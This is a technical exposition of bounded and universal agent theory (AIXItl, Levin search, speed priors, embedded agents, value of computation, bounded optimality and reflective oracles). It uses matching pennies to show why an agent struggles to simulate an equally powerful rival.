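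AIXI*tl* lets programs keep their notes between cycles, so a candidate could spread the simulation over many cycles. In each cycle it would have to pause just before reaching the time limit, output some default action with a modest claim, and continue in the next cycle. At *t* steps per cycle, and with no slowdown, it would complete one of B's cycles in about every million of its own. After ten million rounds it would have computed B's first nine moves. If all nine matched what B really did, this would be fair evidence that B is an AIXI*tl* with these bounds, since the chance of guessing nine coin tosses correctly is 1 in 512, but it wouldn't help A with the next move.

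This estimate leaves out B's setup. A simulation that starts from B's code has to repeat the search for proofs before the simulated B makes its first move. In the example, that search takes about 10³⁴ steps, or 10²⁸ of A's cycles. The candidate can't avoid this by storing the results, because a list of which programs passed could need one bit for each of the million programs, and the candidate is only 20 bits long.

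### Three different reasons for lacking a model of the rival

Two AIXIs that play each other have no correct model of their opponent. The same is true of two agents that use the time-limited mixture and, in practice, of two copies of AIXI*tl*. These problems have different causes and remedies.

AIXI is uncomputable and so lies outside its own hypothesis class. More time would not help, because AIXI's computing time is already unlimited. A reflective oracle solves the problem, but the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

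A rival of the same kind is computable but too slow to be included in the time-limited mixture. In the matching pennies example, the rival takes about 10¹⁸ steps per cycle, and the mixture contains only environments that take at most 10⁶, so the rival's program has a prior probability of zero. The agent may still predict the rival correctly if a faster program in the mixture happens to make the same moves.

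AIXI*tl* judges its candidates by their true value, which is defined by a sum over environments of any speed. The sum includes a rival AIXI*tl*, because the rival is a computable program. But the candidates have to compute their claimed values within *t* steps, and a candidate that can't run the rival in that time usually has to count the reward from that environment as zero.

In this invented example of what can go wrong, three environments fit the history, and the slow one contains the rival. Candidates X and Y would earn the following rewards.

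| Environment | Weight | Reward for X | Reward for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fast environment | 1/4 | 6 | 5 |
| Second fast environment | 1/8 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow environment with the rival | 1/8 | 2 | 10 |
| **True value** | | **2.25** | **3.00** |
| **Claim without the slow environment** | | **2.00** | **1.75** |

Y is the better policy, but AIXI*tl* follows X because X has the higher claim. Both claims are valid, since neither exceeds its policy's true value. The rival has a weight of 1/8 in the true values but does not affect the choice.

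Proofs may offer a way around this. Hutter observes that a candidate can sometimes justify a high claim without running the slow environments that contribute most to it. He compares this to computing the digits of π, where one can prove that a short, slow program gives the same result as a longer, fast one. If a proof showed that B's long calculation always ends in heads, a candidate could count the reward for matching heads without running the calculation. So AIXI*tl* can use some facts about a slow rival, but only those it has a short enough proof of.

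Published descriptions of AIXI*tl* sometimes fail to distinguish it from the time-limited mixture. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes it as an agent that considers only environment models up to length *l*, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) also treats the length bound as a limit on the environment. Both descriptions fit the mixture. In AIXI*tl*, the bounds apply to the programs that choose actions, and a slow opponent keeps its weight in the values that the proofs refer to.

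### Levin search

With a length limit of 20 bits, AIXI*tl* gives a 5-bit program as much time as a 20-bit one and gives a 21-bit program none. Leonid Levin's search method instead gives each program a 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> share of the time, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the share. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program of up to *i* bits for 2<sup>*i*−ℓ</sup> steps. A 20-bit program gets about a million steps in phase 40 and twice as many in phase 41.

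The table compares the two methods for a total of 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 × 10¹².

| Length of program | Fixed slices with *l* = 20 | Levin's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 bits | 0 | 1,024 |

Levin search has no cut-off, so nobody has to choose *l* and *t* in advance. If B's budget stays the same while A's keeps growing, A's simulation of B will eventually finish. With a fixed time per program, it never finishes unless someone raises *t*.

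Levin's shares also favour short programs such as AIXI*tl*. Suppose B's code takes 10,000 bits and *l* is 20,000. Fixed slices give a simulation of B a share of 2<sup>−20,000</sup>, and Levin's method gives it 2<sup>−10,000</sup>. The second share is 2<sup>10,000</sup> times larger but still far too small. If B has the same budget as A, A would need nearly its whole budget to simulate B, and more than that if the simulation runs any slower than B itself.

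Levin designed his method for inversion problems, such as finding the factors of a number, where a program can quickly check whether an answer is right. A forecast of B's next move can't be checked until B has moved, so AIXI*tl* uses proofs about claims instead. Hutter noted in 2000 that its time per cycle contains the same factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup> as Levin search. Because others had applied Levin search successfully to a variety of problems, he hoped that a direct implementation of AIXI*tl* might work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma. He called the algorithm only a first step and expected that it would be very difficult to remove the factor without giving up universality.

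### Speed priors

Instead of cutting slow programs off, an agent can give them less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such weighting, the speed prior, in 2002. Filan and colleagues introduced a variant that weights a string of symbols *x* by

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over the programs *p* that print *x*, and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps *p* takes to do so. A program that takes twice as long gets half the weight, which has the same effect as one extra bit of length. If B needs 10¹² steps to produce its moves so far, its slowness counts like about 40 extra bits. This is a mild penalty compared with the zero probability that B has in the time-limited mixture. (Schmidhuber's version penalises length more heavily, with roughly 2<sup>−2ℓ(*p*)</sup> on top of the fraction.)

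Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor based on their prior learns quickly if the sequence can be generated in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the sequence's length. If such a sequence has no randomness, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of its length. They proved the same for Schmidhuber's prior. Their own prior also works for random sequences whose probabilities are quick to estimate, with an extra loss over *n* symbols of at most order √(*n* log *n*).

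A speed-prior predictor isn't fast itself. Filan and colleagues show how to compute Schmidhuber's prior in exponential time and their own in doubly exponential time. They also prove that no program can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, a diagonal opponent built from the predictor would also run in polynomial time. The predictor should then make very few errors against this opponent, but it would get every symbol wrong, which is a contradiction.

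These guarantees therefore don't cover an opponent that uses a speed prior. Such an opponent still has positive weight because it is computable, but its running time may grow exponentially with the number of rounds. If the running time doubles every round, the penalty for slowness grows by one bit per round. The limit on the number of errors then grows as fast as the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

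When play follows a pattern that can be computed in polynomial time, an opponent that predicts by approximating Schmidhuber's prior would take less time to simulate than the worst case suggests. Filan and colleagues show that a program can approximate this prior in polynomial time on such sequences.

Unlike speed priors, an earlier predictor by Vladimir Vovk fixes the time limit in advance. It runs in polynomial time but only handles sequences within the chosen limit, so there are always somewhat slower polynomial-time sequences that it can't learn. AIXI*tl* has a similar weakness, since whoever builds it has to choose *t* before knowing how much time the opponents will use.

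*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* proposes to avoid fixed time limits by using programming languages in which every program halts. The resulting agents can consider more environments than any fixed time limit allows. But if the language can reverse an output, the diagonal argument applies here too, and an agent that learned to predict everything in its class would itself be outside that class. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* also objects that computing time is still as much of a problem as it is for AIXI*tl*.

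### Slices that grow for promising candidates

A could also give more time to candidates that have done well. Suppose it has 10¹² steps per cycle, gives half to its favourite candidate and divides the rest equally among the others. The favourite now gets 5 × 10¹¹ steps instead of about a million. If B also uses 10¹² steps, the favourite falls short by a factor of two, or twenty with a slowdown factor of 10, rather than by a factor of a million. Some shortfall remains because even the whole budget would not be enough.

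Finding the right favourite is harder. Under AIXI*tl*'s rules, a program that runs out of time gets a claim of zero, so a candidate that needs a longer slice looks worthless until it gets one. A could test the candidate on past rounds. With half the budget and a slowdown factor of 10, the candidate would need about 20 cycles to reproduce one of B's moves (leaving aside B's setup), and A could compare the result with what B did. The candidate would fall further behind in every round, but A would at least learn whether it has the right model of B. A might then look for a quicker way to predict what that model does.

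Letting all slices grow over time doesn't help an agent simulate an equally powerful opponent. A slice that starts at a million steps reaches 10¹² after 20 doublings, which is enough to simulate an opponent that keeps using 10¹² steps. But if B doubles its slices too, the ratio between the two agents' slices never changes.

### The dispute about AIXI*tl* inside its environment

Hutter's agent model puts the agent and the environment on separate machines, which exchange only actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real agent runs on a computer in the same world as its opponents. In 2014, this difference led to a dispute about whether AIXI*tl* is still optimal in that setting.

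The critics used two games to make their case. In the first, a robot has goods worth $1 and a trader has goods worth $100. The trader will trade only if it can read, in the first part of the robot's memory, a simple program that is certain to hand over the robot's goods. A short program written for this game gets the $100 goods every time. AIXI*tl* never gets them, however often it plays, because it controls only its output and can't change the memory that holds its own code.

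In the second game, the robot's payoff depends on how much it computes. If the robot and its partner cooperate, each gets 2. If the robot exploits a cooperating partner, it gets 3 and the partner gets 0, but working out how to do this takes a long calculation that warms up the machine. The partner can feel the heat and defects whenever the robot is warm, which leaves both with 1. The robot therefore does best by cooperating without much computation. AIXI*tl* runs its entire list of programs before every action, so it is always warm and gets 1.

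Defenders replied that the trading game shows a fault in the robot's wiring. Any robot needs a part to translate AIXI*tl*'s output into movements, and the designer could have this part save a copy of AIXI*tl*, run whatever program AIXI*tl* outputs, and then restore the copy. AIXI*tl* could then arrange its memory as the trader demands. Defenders also pointed out that the winning program came from someone who already knew the rules, whereas an agent free to rewrite itself would probably destroy itself before learning them. People can't reprogram their brains or stop them from giving off heat either.

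The critics answered that if AIXI*tl* can overwrite itself, what runs in later cycles may not be AIXI*tl*, so Hutter's proofs no longer apply to it. They also rejected human weakness as an excuse, since they were asking whether AIXI*tl* is an ideal.

Hutter's theorem assumes an environment that responds only to the agent's actions, so neither game contradicts it. The critics are right that the theorem doesn't carry over to an agent whose code or heat others can observe. The defenders' arrangement with a saved copy seems to solve the trading game, but it helps less in the heat game, because AIXI*tl* has to run its whole list before it can output anything, including an instruction to stop computing. The heat game also makes simulation harder in general, because if B reacts to how much A computes, A may change B's move by trying to predict it.

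An agent inside its environment may also have to model itself. *AIXI and Existential Despair* imagines an approximate AIXI running on a computer in a box, with an input wire and an output wire. The agent could model the output signal as set by its own choices, or as set by physics alone, since the computer is a physical object. The essay argues that the purely physical model is simpler and predicts just as well, and that an agent that believed it would see no effect from its own choices and would act erratically.

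Limited time might protect the agent from this belief. It can't fully simulate a world that contains itself, so it can check only a few of the physical model's predictions about the output wire, but it can easily check the other model at nearly every step. The essay doesn't present this as a reliable safeguard. One commenter disputed the argument from simplicity, because AIXI receives its own actions as given and doesn't have to explain them. Another objected that AIXI*tl* could model itself only in the rarest circumstances. The reply was that people can't simulate themselves or each other either, yet they can believe that human behaviour follows from physical law and make useful predictions on that basis.

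Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that must predict its own actions as well as its percepts, treating both as one sequence. They showed that it can fail to learn even an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. The failure requires a specially constructed, uncomputable sequence of actions. If the agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to one at every step, it learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether the version without rescaling would ever choose the actions that make it fail.

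## Agents in a world that keeps moving while they think

AIXI*tl* may take 10¹² steps to choose heads or tails, but it earns the same reward as if it had taken ten, because the environment stops while it computes. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers trace this to how Hutter connects the agent and the environment. Each is a Turing machine that stands still while the other computes its next output. The two machines share no clock, so the agent can't tell whether the environment took a second or a billion years to produce the latest percept.

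In chess with a clock, or in a market where prices change every second, an agent does nothing else while it simulates an opponent, and the opponent doesn't wait for the result.

### Two machines on one clock

Zimmermann and colleagues put the agent and the environment on the same clock and replace the Turing machines with Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each with a fixed output symbol. At every tick, it reads one symbol and uses only that symbol and its current state to look up its next state in a table. It never halts. The agent's output at one tick is the environment's input at the next, and vice versa.

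The agent can still spread a long calculation over many ticks, but it gives an output at each one, usually its last decision or a preliminary answer. If A and B play matching pennies once per tick and A shows the same side for seven ticks while it calculates, B can win most of those rounds once it notices the pattern.

When an agent and its environment run on the same clock, the agent can improve by finding a better action for the same situation or by finding the same action sooner. Finding the same action sooner brings no extra reward in Hutter's framework, because the environment waits for the agent to act.

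A simulator also needs a head start. Suppose B thinks for *n* ticks before it moves, and A simulates it with a slowdown factor of *s*. If both start at the same moment, A's simulation has covered only *n*/*s* ticks of B's thinking when B moves. To finish in time, A must start at least (*s* − 1)*n* ticks before B, and must already know what input B will receive. With *s* = 2 and *n* = 7, the head start must be at least 7 ticks.

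Moore machines allow *s* = 1, in which case A needs no head start. If A knows B's table and starting state, A can use B's states as its own. A also knows which side it is showing, so at every tick it can look up B's next state and show the matching side. This takes no more states than B has. (B's designer could do the same to a given A, but the two designs can't both succeed against each other.) This works only because a lookup in this model takes one tick, however large the table is. Moore machines measure an agent's size well but leave out the computation within a tick.

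### Gödel agents

A that doesn't know B's table needs a design that works against many opponents. Zimmermann and colleagues define the best such design by its losses. For each environment, they take the highest score that any agent in a given family achieves there. An agent's loss in that environment is the difference between this score and its own. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss across all the environments is as small as possible:

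$$G=\arg\min_{A}\;\max_{E}\;\bigl[\max_{A'}S(A',E)-S(A,E)\bigr]$$

*S*(*A*, *E*) is the score of agent *A* in environment *E*, and *A*′ ranges over the whole family of agents. The invented scores below illustrate the rule for three agents and two opponents.

| | Score against a fast opponent | Score against a slow opponent | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always simulates | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Never simulates | 4 | 8 | 6 |
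| Simulates briefly, then gives up | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The third agent is the Gödel agent, although it isn't the best choice against either opponent. If both families are finite, a Gödel agent always exists. With infinitely many agents there may be none, but if scores are bounded, some agent comes within any chosen ε of the smallest possible loss. These results don't provide a way to build one.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried the idea in a small simulation, which they call preliminary. They generated 500 random environments with five states each and gave every state a random score between 0 and 10. For each agent size from two to eight states, they drew 100,000 random agents and ran each in every environment for 100 steps. The smallest maximal loss was between 5.4 and 6 points per step for all sizes. It fell as the agents gained states, but by less with each additional state.

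The flattening is hard to interpret because the samples cover the sizes unevenly. With six possible inputs and four possible outputs, there are only 65,536 two-state agents, so 100,000 draws include most of them. There are about 10⁴⁸ eight-state agents, so the same number of draws includes almost none of them. Such a sample may miss the best agent for a particular environment, which makes the losses look too low. It may also miss the real Gödel agent, which makes the smallest loss look too high. The environments were also random tables, so the simulation doesn't test how agents cope with opponents that try to predict them.

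### How a shared clock makes universal prediction computable

Like AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable because it cannot determine which programs will stop producing output. *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* (Zimmermann and Cremers, 2012) shows how a predictor can use mathematical proofs to decide how long to wait for each program.

Their predictor works with a fixed logical system. After seeing the *n*-th bit of a sequence, it does the following:

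1. Derive one more theorem. Keep a list of the functions that the theorems so far prove to be total, meaning that they give an answer for every input.
2. Set the time limit *g*(*n*) to the largest value that any function on the list takes at *n*.
3. Run every program of up to *n* bits until it has printed *n* bits or used *g*(*n*) steps.
4. Discard programs that printed a wrong bit. Suspend those that ran out of time, but try them again in later rounds.
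5. Give each remaining program a weight of 2<sup>−(ℓ+*c*)</sup>, where ℓ is its length and *c* is the number of times it has come back from suspension. Use the weights to assign probabilities to the next bit.

The generator-predictor theorem shows that this succeeds if some program that prints the sequence has a running time that eventually stays below a function the logical system can prove total. For any ε > 0, there is then a point after which the predictor gives a probability above 1 − ε to the correct continuation of any length.

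The proof tracks how the weight of each program changes. Once the time limit has overtaken the running time of a suitable program, the predictor never suspends that program again, so its weight stops changing. Each other program eventually makes a mistake, stays suspended, or keeps going in and out of suspension, and in each case its weight goes to zero. The total weight of all programs above a given length can be made as small as we like by choosing a large enough length, so the combined weight of the unsuitable programs also goes to zero. After rescaling, the suitable programs therefore end up with nearly all the probability.

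A stronger logical system can prove that more functions are total, so the predictor can learn sequences that take longer to generate. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this for some extremely fast-growing functions, such as the Ackermann function, but not for all total computable functions. The predictor never learns the sequence of the diagonal opponent from Legg's proof, so by the theorem, no function that the system can prove total bounds that opponent's running time.

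On a shared clock, the predictor needs hardly any logical strength. Zimmermann and Cremers call a sequence synchronous if some program prints it with a bounded average number of steps per bit. If that program needs 1,000 steps per bit, it takes 1,000*n* steps for *n* bits, which is less than *n*² once *n* exceeds 1,000. The same holds for any other constant. A system that can prove the function *n*² total is therefore enough to learn every synchronous sequence, and even the weakest of the five systems that logicians usually compare can prove this.

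A slow generator can become synchronous by sending a signal while it works. Zimmermann and Cremers suggest writing 00 for each passing tick and 10 or 11 for an output bit. The predictor then sees how much time the generator has spent. Prediction was incomputable because the predictor lacked this information.

Such signals also defeat the diagonal opponent. To reverse the forecast for a given position in the sequence, the opponent must calculate that forecast before the clock reaches the position. But the predictor's calculation takes far longer than that, so the opponent gets the forecast too late to use it.

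However, the result has a large gap because the predictor itself doesn't run in real time. With *n*² as its time limit, the prediction after 30 bits can take about 1.9 × 10¹² steps (2.1 billion programs run for 900 steps each), and each further bit roughly doubles this. The generator needs only a constant number of steps per bit. If A and B both used this predictor in real time, neither would finish its first few dozen forecasts in time. Zimmermann and Cremers leave efficiency to later work. They also assume that the environment isn't malicious, which is questionable for an opponent in matching pennies.

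### Agents that their environment computes

Even when an agent shares a clock with its environment, it still runs on a separate machine. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in two stages. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory inside the environment, which can read and change them, but an outside machine still runs the code and returns the result immediately. In the space-time embedded version, the environment also runs the code. The laws of the agent's world then determine how much computation it gets, so the theory no longer needs a time limit like AIXI*tl*'s *t*.

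Orseau and Ring define the value of such an agent by

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>*t*</sub> is the content of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, π<sub><*t*</sub> is its history before that, and ρ gives the probability of each possible next content. The function *u* measures how good the history is, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the importance of time *t*. The formula has no separate term for actions because anything the agent does is a change in the world. Among starting programs up to a given length, the best agent is the one with the highest value.

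As an example, they describe a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells and scores a point for each time step that a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The agent would have to calculate a glider's path using cells that follow the same rules at the same speed as the glider's, so its forecast could come too late to help.

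The definition needs no special rule to account for the time an agent spends simulating others. If running a copy of B takes so long that a glider hits the heart, the program gets a lower value. An embedded agent's calculations also change the world they are about, but Orseau and Ring need no theory of self-reference because they compare finished programs and pick the one with the highest score, whether or not it models itself. They don't give a method for finding that program, which would require knowing ρ, the laws of the agent's own world. They also show that no agent can match every other agent in all space-embedded worlds, even in the long run. For any agent, there is a world where rewards depend on the agent's code, so that this agent gets nothing and every other agent is rewarded at every step.

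Looking ahead is especially hard for an agent that might acquire a faster computer. *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard) points out that such an agent can't use its limited resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones. It could simulate its future self slowly, but the environment would keep changing in the meantime. The agent has the same problem when it simulates a faster opponent.

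Hibbard proposes an agent that learns from its history instead. After each action, it calculates how much value followed and stores the result as an extra observation. It then learns a model that predicts these values and takes the action with the highest prediction, without searching through possible futures. He mentions a study of chess programs in which playing strength rose regularly with search depth, so one can estimate how well a deeper-searching program will play before building it. With this kind of estimate, A can predict how strong B will be but not which move B will make. Learning the model also takes a lot of computation. By Hibbard's account, the resources needed to compute it exactly grow exponentially with the length of the history.

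### The value of a computation

An agent that loses reward while it thinks has to decide how long to go on thinking. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the modern theory of this decision to two papers from 1968, by Matheson and by I. J. Good, who wanted to control the search in chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it around 1990 and tested it on the board game Othello. It treats each computation as an action with a value of its own:

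$$\text{value of a computation}=\text{expected gain from a better choice of action}-\text{cost of the delay}$$

A computation has no gain unless it might change what the agent does. A thousand steps that only confirm the move A was already going to make are a pure loss. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the rule that follows from the definition, that the agent should stop and act as soon as no computation has positive value. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) adds that the loss from delay can be a separate term only under certain assumptions. They fail, for example, when a move becomes useless if it comes late while its alternatives stay as good as before.

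In an example with invented numbers, A has B's code and input from the beginning, and the slowdown factor is 2. A earns 1 for each tick of ordinary work and nothing while it simulates. After 100 ticks it meets B once, and it earns 30 if it has anticipated B's move. A guess takes no time and is right half the time, so it is worth 15 on average, while a certain forecast is worth 30. The simulation therefore adds at most 15, so A should simulate for no more than 15 ticks.

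| B thinks for | Simulation takes | Net gain over guessing | Best share of the 100 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 2 ticks | +13 | 2% |
| 4 ticks | 8 ticks | +7 | 8% |
| 7 ticks | 14 ticks | +1 | 14% |
| 8 ticks | 16 ticks | −1 | 0% |
| 20 ticks | 40 ticks | −25 | 0% |

Simulating an opponent is worthwhile only if it thinks for at most 7 ticks, and at 7 the benefit is marginal. The limit comes from the work A would miss, not from a lack of time, since even the last simulation in the table would finish before the meeting. The limit also depends on how well A can guess. If A's guesses were right nine times in ten, a simulation would add only 3, and A should simulate only opponents that think for a single tick.

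Hay and colleagues prove a general version of the 15-tick limit. If each computation reduces utility by *c*, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. Here, perfect information is worth 30 − 15 = 15, and *c* is 1 per tick.

A natural shortcut is to judge each step of computing as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues show that this rule can only err by stopping too early, because the best policy continues whenever the rule does. This error is serious for simulation. If B thinks for 7 ticks, the first 13 ticks of A's simulation reveal nothing about B's move. The first tick therefore looks like a loss of 1, so A never starts, even though the whole simulation would be worth running.

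Deciding whether to simulate takes time too. Against the opponent that thinks for 7 ticks, A loses its entire gain if it spends one tick on the decision. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), Russell and Wefald recognised that choosing computations perfectly is intractable. If the agent already reasons well, perfect control of its reasoning can even leave it worse off than no control, because it reaches the same answer later.

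### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, respond to this difficulty by judging the agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions. They start from a machine *M* that runs a program for one time step at a time. If the program hasn't reached a decision by the end of a step, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that fits on the same machine does better in the given environments:

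$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\,\in\,L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

*L*<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of programs that *M* can run, and *V* is the average value of the resulting behaviour over the environments in **E**, weighted by their probabilities.

They illustrate the definition with chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Most don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. Such a program need not divide its time by any rule a person would recognise.

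Russell and Subramanian can find the best program exactly for a simple class of agents that choose among ready-made procedures, each with a known quality *q* and running time *t*. With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each unit of time instead reduces the score by *c*, the best program is the procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*. In the illustration, guessing scores 15 and simulation scores 30 − 2*n*, so the dividing line is again between 7 and 8 ticks.

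If the deadline can come at any moment, the best program may run several procedures in a row, from quick and rough to slow and accurate. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At six letters per minute, a sequence of recognition programs did about 7% better than the best single one. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know exactly when it will meet B should have a guess ready before it begins a simulation.

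They also describe a program that doesn't need to know the time pressure in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of one unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, its answer at any moment is at least as good as that of a program designed for the particular situation. This comes close to a universal way of dividing time, but it has two weaknesses here. First, if A and B are equals, A doesn't have a machine four times faster than B's. Second, when the value of an answer falls at a steady rate with time, someone still has to tell the program how good an answer must be before it stops, and that threshold depends on the rate.

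### Why A cannot fix the division in advance

If A knew that B thinks for 7 ticks, A could set aside 14 ticks to run its copy of B. Usually A doesn't know, so it must choose a cut-off and guess if the copy hasn't produced a move by then. With the payoffs from the illustration, the best cut-off depends on which opponents A is likely to meet. The table shows A's average gain over guessing immediately.

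| Opponents | No simulation | Cut-off at 6 ticks | Cut-off at 14 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half think for 3 ticks, half for 100 | 0 | **+1.5** | −2.5 |
| Half think for 7 ticks, half for 100 | **0** | −6 | −6.5 |
| All think for 7 ticks | 0 | −6 | **+1** |

Each column is best for one group of opponents and worse than another column for the rest, so the bounded-optimal program depends on the set of opponents even when the machine and the payoffs stay the same. AIXI*tl*'s fixed slices amount to choosing the same column for every opponent.

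Learning how fast B is is worth some of A's time. In the first group, if A could learn in advance which kind of opponent it faces, it would simulate only the fast ones and gain 4.5 on average instead of 1.5, so it should give up to 3 ticks to find out. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) calls this the value of computational information. In its version of decision theory, the agent chooses which machine to run rather than which action to take, and facts about how well a machine performs have a value like any other facts.

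The best cut-off can also change while the simulation is running. Suppose nine in ten opponents think for 1 tick and the rest for 8. A should start, because it will probably have the answer after 2 ticks. If it doesn't, A knows that it faces a slow opponent, which it would not have started simulating had it known. But A has already used 2 of the 16 ticks needed, and the remaining 14 will produce a forecast worth 15, so it should finish. A then uses more than the 15 ticks that a perfect forecast is worth. This does not violate Hay and colleagues' limit, which applies only to the average.

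Without any probabilities, A could fall back on the Gödel agent's rule and minimise its largest loss, measured against the best it could have done. This barely narrows the choice, because every even cut-off from 0 to 12 ticks has the same largest loss, 13. An agent that never simulates loses 13 against an opponent that thinks for 1 tick. An agent that gives up after 12 ticks loses 13 against an opponent that thinks for 7, because it wastes 12 ticks and misses a gain of 1.

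B may also change how long it thinks. If B knows A's payoffs and usually thinks for 7 ticks, it can add one idle tick to its calculation so that simulating it is no longer worth A's time. A's best cut-off then becomes part of a game in which both sides choose how long to think.

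## Reflective oracles and the modelling of equally powerful agents

Even unlimited computing time would not let A and B both predict each other with certainty in matching pennies. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will finish, would not help either. As Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot always predict another program that has one too. They introduce a different imaginary device, the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Agents that share a reflective oracle can predict each other. The oracle answers instantly, so results about it describe what equally powerful agents could know about each other if prediction took no time.

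### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game end up close to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player chooses the best policy given its beliefs and those beliefs contain a grain of truth. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability to the policies the other players actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best replies of players whose beliefs range over that class.

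The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this is hard. Adding tit-for-tat to the class of policies that Leike and colleagues consider puts the best reply outside that class. Suppose A believes with probability 0.9 that B always defects and with probability 0.1 that B plays tit-for-tat (these numbers are invented). A should defect in round 1, because B probably will too. If B cooperates instead, A knows that B plays tit-for-tat. As long as A values each round at more than a third of the one before, it should then cooperate, getting a reward of 0 in round 2 and 3/4 in every later round. So A's best policy begins with defection and sometimes returns to cooperation. No policy in the class does this, because the original policies never cooperate again after a defection and tit-for-tat never begins with one.

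Expanding the class to include all policies doesn't solve the problem. That class contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member a positive probability. The class of computable policies is countable but leaves out incomputable agents like AIXI.

### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved that no class of policies can have four reasonable properties at once in certain repeated games. His result requires a game with no weakly dominant action, meaning no action that is always at least as good as the others. The reward a player can guarantee with a fixed action must also be lower than the reward it can get by replying to any fixed action of its opponent. Matching pennies qualifies, since these rewards are 0 and 1. Wyeth and colleagues list the four properties as follows:

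- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for every randomising policy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a reply in the class that is close to the best one.

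The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies. Suppose A has a deterministic policy that is close to a best reply. By symmetry, B's possible policies include the diagonal opponent, which beats A in every round. If A learned to predict this opponent, A could win by matching it. So A either fails to learn to predict this opponent or isn't playing close to a best reply. The argument requires A's policy to be deterministic.

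Dean Foster and Peyton Young obtained a different impossibility result by changing the payoffs slightly at random. Suppose A's payoff for matching on heads becomes 1.003 instead of 1. A is now willing to randomise only if it expects B to play heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.003, or about 0.49925. If the changes come from a continuous range, A's belief has zero probability of equalling the required number exactly. A therefore plays one side for certain, and so does B. If they learned to predict each other, the loser would switch sides. So with probability one, they neither learn to predict each other nor reach a Nash equilibrium.

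### How a reflective oracle answers

A question to the oracle consists of a program *T*, an input *x* and a threshold *p*. It means "does *T* output 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*?" The program may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle too. The oracle *O* answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. Leike and colleagues call it reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every question:

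$$\Pr[T^O(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\Pr[T^O(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

Here *T*<sup>*O*</sup> is the program *T* with access to *O*. If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. For example, a program might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise run forever.

| Threshold *p* | Oracle's answer |
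|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 |
| From 0.3 to 0.5 | Either, or random |
| Above 0.5 | 0 |

Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single cut-off, which could be 0.42 in this example. A caller can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth. The caller can then treat the program as if it output 1 with probability 0.42 and 0 with probability 0.58. The oracle has divided the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs.

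Because the oracle may divide this probability in any way, its answers don't reveal whether a program finishes. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem.

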